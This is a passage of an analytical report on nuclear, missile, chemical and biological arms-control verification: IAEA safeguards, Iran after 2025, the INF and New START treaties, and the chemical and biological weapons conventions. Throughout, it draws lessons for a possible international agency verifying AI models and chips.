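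Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest states. Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation, and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of cases. They would then raise the alarm when about 132 kg (1.645 × 80) appeared to be missing. A state would have to divert about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs, before the alarm had a 95 percent chance of going off.

Balancing the accounts every month makes smaller losses detectable. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, so a 1 percent error is under 7 kg and, by the same arithmetic, the alarm becomes reliable at about 22 kg. But a state that took 3 kg a month would stay far below that level and have 36 kg by the end of the year. Accounting alone therefore cannot meet the agency's goal at a plant this size. Inspectors also need cameras, seals, design checks and long periods on site to show that there was no way to take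 the plutonium out.

This example is close to the worst case. Few plants are this large, although Japan designed its Rokkasho plant for about this output. At an ordinary power station, the uranium sits in sealed fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so measurement error cannot explain a missing one.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Accounts have a more basic weakness, since they cover only what a state has declared. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret enrichment programme. One of its methods separated uranium isotopes with giant magnets, and near Fallujah inspectors photographed lorries taking the equipment away while Iraqi guards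 fired warning shots. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there.

The agency had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct, but had done little to check that it was complete. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of past work. On such visits, called *complementary access*, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles in 2019 and 2020 at three places in Iran that the government had never declared.

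Even with these rights, inspectors need some idea of where to look. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the agency then inspected and found violations. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force, according to the IAEA, but in dozens of others inspectors still depend largely on the state's own declaration.

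### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain the uranium traces. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November. American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

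Inspectors have since been able to visit only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power station, most recently in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. So the ban on access covers undamaged sites as well as bombed ones.

The main worry is the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began in June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and inferred the rest from the plants' operating records. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or slightly more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer say how large the stockpile is, what it consists of or where it is. It aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter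 (IAEA, 2025). By mid-November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check the stock for seventeen months.

Satellite images only partly make up for this. Early in 2026 the agency saw vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. On 12 June 2025 Iran had declared another enrichment plant, also at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

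The agency has said it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted the uranium, but it has not accused Iran of doing so. Its statement is a useful warning to other governments, even though it does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. An AI agency that lost access to a data centre could issue the same kind of warning.

Governments were slow to act on the warning. The Board was supposed to report Iran's violation to the Security Council, but put this off at five meetings from June 2025 to June 2026 to give Iran time to cooperate. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, acknowledges that waiting achieved nothing. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

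The Council responded to a similar report in 2006 by ordering Iran to halt some of its nuclear activities, and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China can veto any measure and have said the referral has no legal basis. When Grossi briefed the Council in October, both countries voted against the meeting's agenda.

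Iran objects that inspection has become a danger to it. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, said on 29 November that the agency cannot demand access to sites under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports. This is partly unfair, because Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and Iran had left the uranium traces unexplained for years before the attacks. Still, any state considering opening its sites to inspectors will have noticed that Iran's declared plants were among the targets. The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants, and because of them the agency no longer knows where the uranium is.

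The dispute has changed little since. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to readmit inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi has suggested smaller technical steps towards normal inspections. Iran says it will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

### The states that need not open their doors

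Comparisons between the IAEA and an AI agency often omit that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to open their military programmes, or even their civilian plants, to IAEA inspectors. All five have made voluntary offers under which the IAEA may apply safeguards at some facilities.

Nuclear Engineering International quotes the agency's standard conclusion about the nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers only "selected facilities" and says that material there stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". These states can therefore withdraw material from safeguards without breaking any rule. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and the agency checks only particular facilities and materials there.

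The standard safeguards agreement leaves a gap for military use, even in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. It allows them to take nuclear material out of normal safeguards to fuel a submarine's reactor, under an arrangement they must make with the agency. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, expects to be among the first to need such an arrangement.

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would have the right to inspect Brazil and Japan, but not the armed forces of the United States or China. Inspecting those forces would require terms that the nuclear powers have never accepted from the IAEA for their own weapons.

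Safeguards also depend on a clear line between permitted and forbidden use. A country like Japan may use plutonium to generate electricity but not to build a bomb, so diverting plutonium from its civilian programme to a weapon is a violation. No comparable rule forbids armies from using AI. The leaders who met in Shenzhen promised to involve a human in major operations, and a company could transfer a model to an army without breaking that promise. Even an agency that detected every such transfer would not know whether the army was involving a human in those operations.

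### Plutonium, model weights and chips

Fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, is well suited to inspection because it is scarce, countable and hard to copy. Making it requires expensive reactors or enrichment plants, and the material gives off radiation that instruments can measure. Processing it also tends to leave particles behind, and inspectors in Iran found such particles years after the work was done.

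Model weights are harder to track than nuclear material. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. The drive emits no radiation for inspectors to detect. A material balance would not reveal a theft either, because copying leaves the original in place.

Advanced AI chips are a better match for nuclear material. Few companies can design them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chips also can't be copied the way software can. Inspectors could count them as they count fuel assemblies, without the measurement error that comes with a tank of plutonium solution.

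But counting chips is easier than knowing how they are being used. To make a bomb from the fuel in a power reactor, someone must remove it and process it elsewhere, which cameras and seals can reveal, whereas a chip can run a forbidden training job without leaving its rack. Counting would have to be combined with a check on how the owner uses the chips, and researchers have proposed several methods for this.

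It would also be hard to agree on a significant quantity of chips. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A limit that is safe today could be too generous in a few years. And a material balance needs an opening stock, but companies have already sold millions of AI chips around the world, and nobody has a complete record of where they are. An agency could start with new chips as they leave the factory and wait for the old ones to become obsolete, but its accounts would have a gap until then.

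In 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison described three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise them, private companies rather than governments drive AI development; AI is digital, while nuclear weapons are physical and need large infrastructure; and AI advances so fast that it may change before diplomats finish negotiating.

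Private ownership is the easiest of these to answer, since the IAEA already inspects reactors owned by private electricity companies in Japan and elsewhere. AI companies have more to lose from a dishonest inspector, however, because stolen model weights would give a rival the finished product, whereas a fuel count is worth little to anyone. An AI agency would therefore need stricter limits on what its inspectors could see or take away.

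AI's digital form is a stronger objection, and its reliance on physical chips only partly answers it. Fujimoto and Benz describe AI as advancing in small laboratories and computing clusters. The largest training runs still need big facilities that inspectors could find, but the objection holds for finished models.

Technology can change faster than governments can amend a treaty, which is a problem if the treaty's main text sets technical limits. Negotiators can avoid this problem by putting the basic duty in the treaty and the details in documents that officials can revise more easily. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency set an earlier deadline for submitting plant designs by changing a subsidiary arrangement, without reopening the treaty.

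Larger changes have been much slower. The model Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme. In AI, GPT-3 is six years older than today's models, and it could write passable paragraphs but could not reliably do arithmetic. Each state must then accept the new safeguards rules for itself. Iran signed its Additional Protocol in December 2003, applied it provisionally for two periods, and has never brought it into force.

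## Telling two Soviet missiles apart under the INF Treaty

The IAEA inspects on behalf of all its members, but under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own officers to inspect each other's missile bases. The treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By the end of May 1991, they had eliminated all of the almost 2,700 missiles they had declared.

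The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and had a range of 10,500 km. Both travelled in and launched from sealed canisters on large trucks. The Soviet Union intended to convert some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, and American negotiators feared that a canister at one of these bases might still hold an SS-20.

### What looked alike

The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) describes the SS-20 and SS-25 as similar in outward appearance, with identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. (A stage is a section of a rocket with its own engine.) The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger, so an SS-20 could have fitted inside an SS-25 canister. Fujimoto and Benz's description of the two missiles as "externally identical" is therefore too strong.

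Article VI of the INF Treaty let a party build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, as long as no other stage was similar. The two Soviet missiles' first stages looked the same but were different parts, and anyone who could see or measure the second stages could tell the missiles apart. At a base, however, the canister hid both stages.

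The negotiators used one method at the factory and another at the bases. Both missiles came from a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where American inspectors monitored the gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Coe and Vaynman write that an X-ray scanner at Votkinsk measured the second stage through the canister without revealing other details of the permitted missile. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

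### Counting warheads from outside

Inspectors at the bases told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Plutonium constantly emits neutrons because some of its atoms split spontaneously, and many of these neutrons pass through the canister wall. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons along the canister than one does. The detectors were fairly simple. For START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission specified two detectors that used helium-3 gas and polyethylene. The plastic slows the neutrons, and the gas absorbs them, producing electrical pulses that the instrument counts.

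The inspectors first needed benchmark radiation readings for each type of missile. According to the official American inspection history, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a special team visited two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s. The team took the readings at both bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. That December the two governments agreed on the procedure for later visits.

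On those visits, inspectors measured each canister from outside and compared the result with the benchmark. The missile counted as permitted if the two differed by no more than 50 percent; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. For example, if the benchmark at some point along an SS-25 canister was 100 neutrons, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass. Three similar warheads might produce about 300, a difference large enough to allow such a wide tolerance.

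Because the test counted warheads and did not identify the rocket itself, an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed. Whatever the readings, inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have the host open it. If one of nine canisters held a disguised missile, they would have had an 11 percent chance of finding it in a single visit and a 69 percent chance over ten visits. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk also made it harder to bring in a newly built SS-20.

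The inspectors learned very little else. They could measure only the intensity of the neutrons, from outside the canisters. An instrument that recorded the energies of the gamma rays could have revealed which isotopes a warhead contained, and perhaps something about its design. Soviet escorts watched every measurement, both sides recorded the data, and each kept a copy of the signed report, so Moscow knew exactly what the Americans had learned. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, these measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear components of the weapons.

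Each visit was also limited to ten inspectors and 24 hours, and the host had to get the team to the site within nine hours. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60.

### Why most arms never come under control

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely let their rivals inspect wherever they like. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should often prefer a deal that preserves the balance between them and saves money. The usual explanation for why they don't make one is fear of cheating, but a state could remove that fear by allowing such inspections.

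Their answer is the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how the guards work, where the fuel is and whether the troops are competent. In their model, a deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that limit allows, no deal is possible.

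A simplified version of the model illustrates this. Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 70 if the other side catches it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 30 percent, because the expected gain (0.7 × 30) then equals the expected loss (0.3 × 70). Suppose also that each percentage point of detection gives the rival military information worth 1, and that the rival values the deal at 50. The rival will keep the deal only if detection stays below 50 percent, so any level between 30 and 50 percent works. If inspections reveal twice as much, the maximum drops to 25 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, so no deal is possible even though both sides would have liked one.

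A strong temptation to cheat therefore does not by itself prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the rivals could always agree to enough of them. A side that cheated might still arm quickly, but its rival would know at once and be no worse off than without a deal.

The INF negotiations fit this account well. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States and might learn about stealth technology and radar. The proposal got the nickname "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet officials inspect the breakfast cereal's factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections entirely. A deal became possible once the negotiators settled on limited visits and a scanner that recorded only the information they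 needed.

Politics in Moscow had also changed, and here the evidence for the theory is less clear. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would endanger the country. Coe and Vaynman count this as a reassessment of the trade-off, which is fair, but a different Soviet leadership might have refused the same inspection plan. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that uncertainty from a change of leadership or social unrest can lead rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The trade-off therefore explains which deals are impossible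 more convincingly than it predicts when rivals will make the possible ones.

It also explains some refusals to allow inspection that look like signs of cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing UN inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

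Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the UN, and a rival still used them to spy, so a state will want to know who else can read an AI agency's notes before it lets the agency in.

### Measurements that hide what they measure

Another way around the trade-off is to limit what the instrument shows the inspector. An *information barrier* is a device that takes a detailed measurement of a warhead but displays only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. The inspector sees a green or red light, and the data stay inside the device. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

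Both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that the box secretly stores the data, while the inspector fears that it shows green whatever it measures. The two sides can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. But the host will want to keep any box that has measured a real warhead, so the inspector can't examine that one afterwards.

*Zero-knowledge* verification avoids recording the secret at all. The term comes from cryptography, where it means proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version for warheads, which compares a suspect object with one that both sides accept as genuine:

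1. The host knows how many neutrons should pass through each part of a genuine warhead, and secretly preloads a set of detectors with the difference from a fixed total. Where the host expects 300 neutrons and the total is 1,000, it preloads 700.
2. The host prepares two such sets, and the inspector decides at random which one goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the suspect one.
3. The two sides send a beam of neutrons through both objects and read the detectors. If the objects match and the host has been honest, every detector shows about 1,000, which tells the inspector nothing about the design.

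If the suspect object is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through at that point, its detector shows 1,100. The host could preload one set to compensate for the fake, but would then have to guess which object the inspector would put that set behind. A wrong guess produces bad readings behind both objects. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.

In the numerical example above, halving how much each percentage point of detection reveals would raise the maximum from 50 to 100 percent, so the rivals could agree on any level above 30. Both methods are attractive for this reason, but no arms treaty has yet used either. Researchers tested the zero-knowledge method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, not on warheads. The method also proves only that two objects match, so the parties still need a genuine warhead to compare against. The INF inspectors solved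 a simpler version of this problem by taking their benchmark measurements at bases where both sides agreed which missile was present.

Proving that an object is *not* a warhead is easier than proving that it is one, because there is no design for the measurement to reveal. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a trial of this approach in Switzerland. The scenario was an agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases, and inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that the items there were not nuclear. They modelled their procedures partly on New START, the last of the American-Russian treaties.

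### New START and its expiry

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over cheating. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* recounts that the US government complained from at least 2013 that Russia was violating the agreement, and formally withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the charge. Inspection rights had expired in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, and withdrawal was the main penalty it could impose.

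That left New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

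Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads first. If the host declared that a covered object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The rules even specified that they could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The two governments also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. By early 2023, they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

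The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges but promised to keep to the central limits. Vladimir Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance, but inspections would have given Washington better evidence of whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

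In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but he did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that there were no binding limits on the US or Russian arsenals and no active negotiations.

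Public reporting up to early December gives no sign that a successor to the treaty is in force. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under the current conditions. Trump said on 19 October that he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at the Shenzhen summit, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. But Beijing was reluctant to join because its arsenal is much smaller. On 16 November the news agency RIA Novosti reported that the US ambassador to NATO thought a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible.

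### What the missiles had that software lacks

The inspectors could tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 because their warheads emitted different patterns of neutrons, which the Soviet Union could not easily fake or switch off. A targeting program emits nothing comparable. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of equal military importance, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

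The missiles were also few, came from one factory and sat at bases that the Soviet Union had declared, so opening even one canister could seriously deter cheating. By contrast, an army can copy a program onto thousands of machines, many of which also have ordinary uses. Military AI has both features that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue make arms control harder: outsiders can't easily distinguish military from civilian uses of the technology, and it is deeply integrated into both armies and the economy.

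The missiles also changed slowly. The benchmarks from 1989 remained useful because replacing a warhead design takes years, whereas a benchmark for a software program might be out of date after the next update.

The last advantage was political rather than physical, since each side let the other's inspectors in to get the same access in return. Governments could make that bargain over military AI if they wanted to. The Soviet Union refused inspections of its missiles for most of the Cold War, but American inspectors arrived less than two years after the Politburo overruled Akhromeev.

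## Biological and chemical weapons, one ban with inspectors and one without

The missiles banned by the INF Treaty had no civilian use. Toxic chemicals and dangerous germs are closer to AI, because companies and laboratories also need them to make plastics, medicines and vaccines. States have banned chemical and biological weapons completely, but only the chemical ban has inspectors.

Both treaties define the weapon mainly by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds no more than that purpose requires. A state therefore can't get around either ban by inventing a new poison. An earlier ban with narrower wording failed. Before the First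 World War, states outlawed poison gas only if it came from projectiles. As Lamberth and Scharre recount, Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowable because the gas came from canisters.

### What the chemical inspectors check

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists chemicals that governments must account for. These lists, called *schedules*, rank chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. They determine what a company must report and how closely inspectors examine the company, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

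| Group | Examples | Ordinary uses | Yearly amount that a site must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | More than 100 g at most research laboratories |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | More than 1 tonne for most, far less for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and pesticides | More than 30 tonnes |
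| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Most of the chemical industry | More than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types |

Each government collects these figures from its companies and declares them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors visit some of the plants, with 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and five days for a Schedule 3 site. They compare the equipment with the declaration, read production records and sometimes take samples. To protect trade secrets, they can set their instruments to report only matches with the OPCW's library of relevant chemicals, much as an information barrier hides the details of a warhead.

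The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero welcomed a budget that will restore industry inspections to 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every twenty years. Inspectors visit the more sensitive plants more often, but routine visits alone would probably miss a state that misused an ordinary factory for a few months.

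The OPCW has had more success with weapons that states admitted to having. Its inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

For undeclared sites, the convention provides for *challenge inspections*. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under *managed access*, the host may cover equipment and lock away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

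No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, although governments have often accused one another of cheating. A request is a public accusation, and it may reveal what the accuser's spies know. If the inspectors find nothing because the host has moved the evidence, the host can claim to have been cleared. The OPCW's then head, Fernando Arias, told governments in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his staff cannot start any investigation and that only member states can take decisive action.

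The November speech accuses Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces, which Russia denies. Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible but not for a challenge inspection in Russia, which is understandable because much of the evidence is on Ukrainian battlefields. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

### Syria's violations and the response

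In Syria, the OPCW detected violations it had no power to stop. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and the attacks continued. The OPCW confirmed that people in the town of Khan Shaykhun were exposed to sarin in April 2017. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three chemical attacks in March 2017.

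The UN Security Council promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria did not comply. Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, but Russia and China vetoed them. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase without the Council's authorisation.

The OPCW's own penalty was mild. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria a deadline for three measures, including a declaration of its remaining weapons. The Syrian Network for Human Rights writes that the government completed none of them. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW. Syria remained a member, and Assad's government still did not make a full declaration.

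Access improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that Arias met the new leaders in Damascus two months later, after what the OPCW called "11 years of obstruction". In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions. Syria had regained its rights by October, and Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) welcomed this in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The work isn't finished, and the OPCW (2026) issued its 152nd monthly report on Syria in May.

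Syria's sites opened only because the government changed, which the convention could not bring about. But the earlier detection was useful because the inspectors returned with years of evidence and a list of unanswered questions, which would have been hard to assemble if they had started in 2025.

### A ban that relies on trust

The Biological Weapons Convention has about 190 members but no inspectors. Its four-person support unit in Geneva organises meetings and collects paperwork, but has no authority to check whether it is true. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), by comparison, has about 500 staff.

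Most of that paperwork consists of annual declarations, which members agreed in the 1980s to exchange as confidence-building measures. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, defence research, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. Only about half the members submit them in a typical year.

A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The only complaint so far came in 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

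The Soviet Union exploited this lack of checks from the start. It was one of the convention's three official custodians, yet in the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons under cover of civilian research. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

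American officials suspected a leak and said so in 1980, but they had no right to investigate and lacked evidence of the programme's size. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, provided much of that evidence in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, and American and Russian scientists then visited Sverdlovsk. They plotted where the victims had been and found that most lay along a narrow line downwind of the plant. Investigators could have tested the meat story in much the same way in 1979 if the convention had given them access.

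### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments began negotiating a legally binding verification protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages.

Under the draft, members would have declared their defence programmes, their most secure laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites that worked with dangerous agents. A new organisation would have picked declared sites at random and made short visits with two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much the visitors saw. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility. A facility investigation would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's council, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons ban goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council object.

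On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes to it would be enough. He argued that it would do little to detect or deter cheating, because germ weapons research is small-scale, easy to hide and hard to tell from legitimate work. He also argued that visits would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. A visitor to a biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases American troops had no protection against, and a visitor to a drug company might learn how it grew a valuable strain. The United States had the most to expose because it had the largest biodefence programme and biotechnology industry.

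Biological weapons were indeed hard to detect. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that 100 kg of anthrax spores released over Washington on a clear, calm night could kill between one and three million people, while a tonne of sarin would kill 3,000 to 8,000. A biological arsenal can therefore be very small, and its makers can grow it from a few cells when they need it. The same equipment also makes vaccines, and a crew can sterilise it before visitors arrive.

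Supporters of the protocol, such as Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists, thought Mahley was holding it to the wrong standard. They expected declarations and visits to make a cover story harder to maintain, and investigations to let governments follow up tips, but they did not expect a random visit to catch a weapons programme. American companies already accepted chemical inspections, and several governments had run practice visits in which managers protected their trade secrets. US negotiators had also caused some of the protocol's weaknesses by pushing for narrower declarations and tighter limits on visits.

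Secret American research supported both sides. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment on the open market, to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do the same. The project showed that they could, which fitted Mahley's argument that such a plant would be hard to find. But it also resembled the first stage of a weapons programme, and the United States had not declared it, so other governments had good reason to want more information about American biodefence.

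The American criticism of random visits is persuasive, but it does not justify having no right to investigate. Pasechnik, a defector, had given governments leads they could have followed up, and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk had pointed to a particular plant. Inspectors who can act on such evidence do not have to find a hidden laboratory by chance. Even then, the host might have removed the evidence, and the draft's majority vote could have blocked some requests for investigation.

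Other countries besides the United States also stood in the way of an agreement. China, Iran and others wanted to loosen the export controls on biological goods, and Russia wanted changes of its own. Most governments were still ready to continue from Tóth's text, but the negotiations stopped without American support.

Members tried again in 2022 by creating a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. But in the group's August 2026 session, American diplomats raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

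By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They are further from verification than this figure suggests, because the draft leaves that subject to a new group. In a United Nations transcript, a diplomat proposes that the group discuss prohibited activities, the types and quantities of germs, and equipment and means of delivery. Negotiators discussed much of this in the 1990s.

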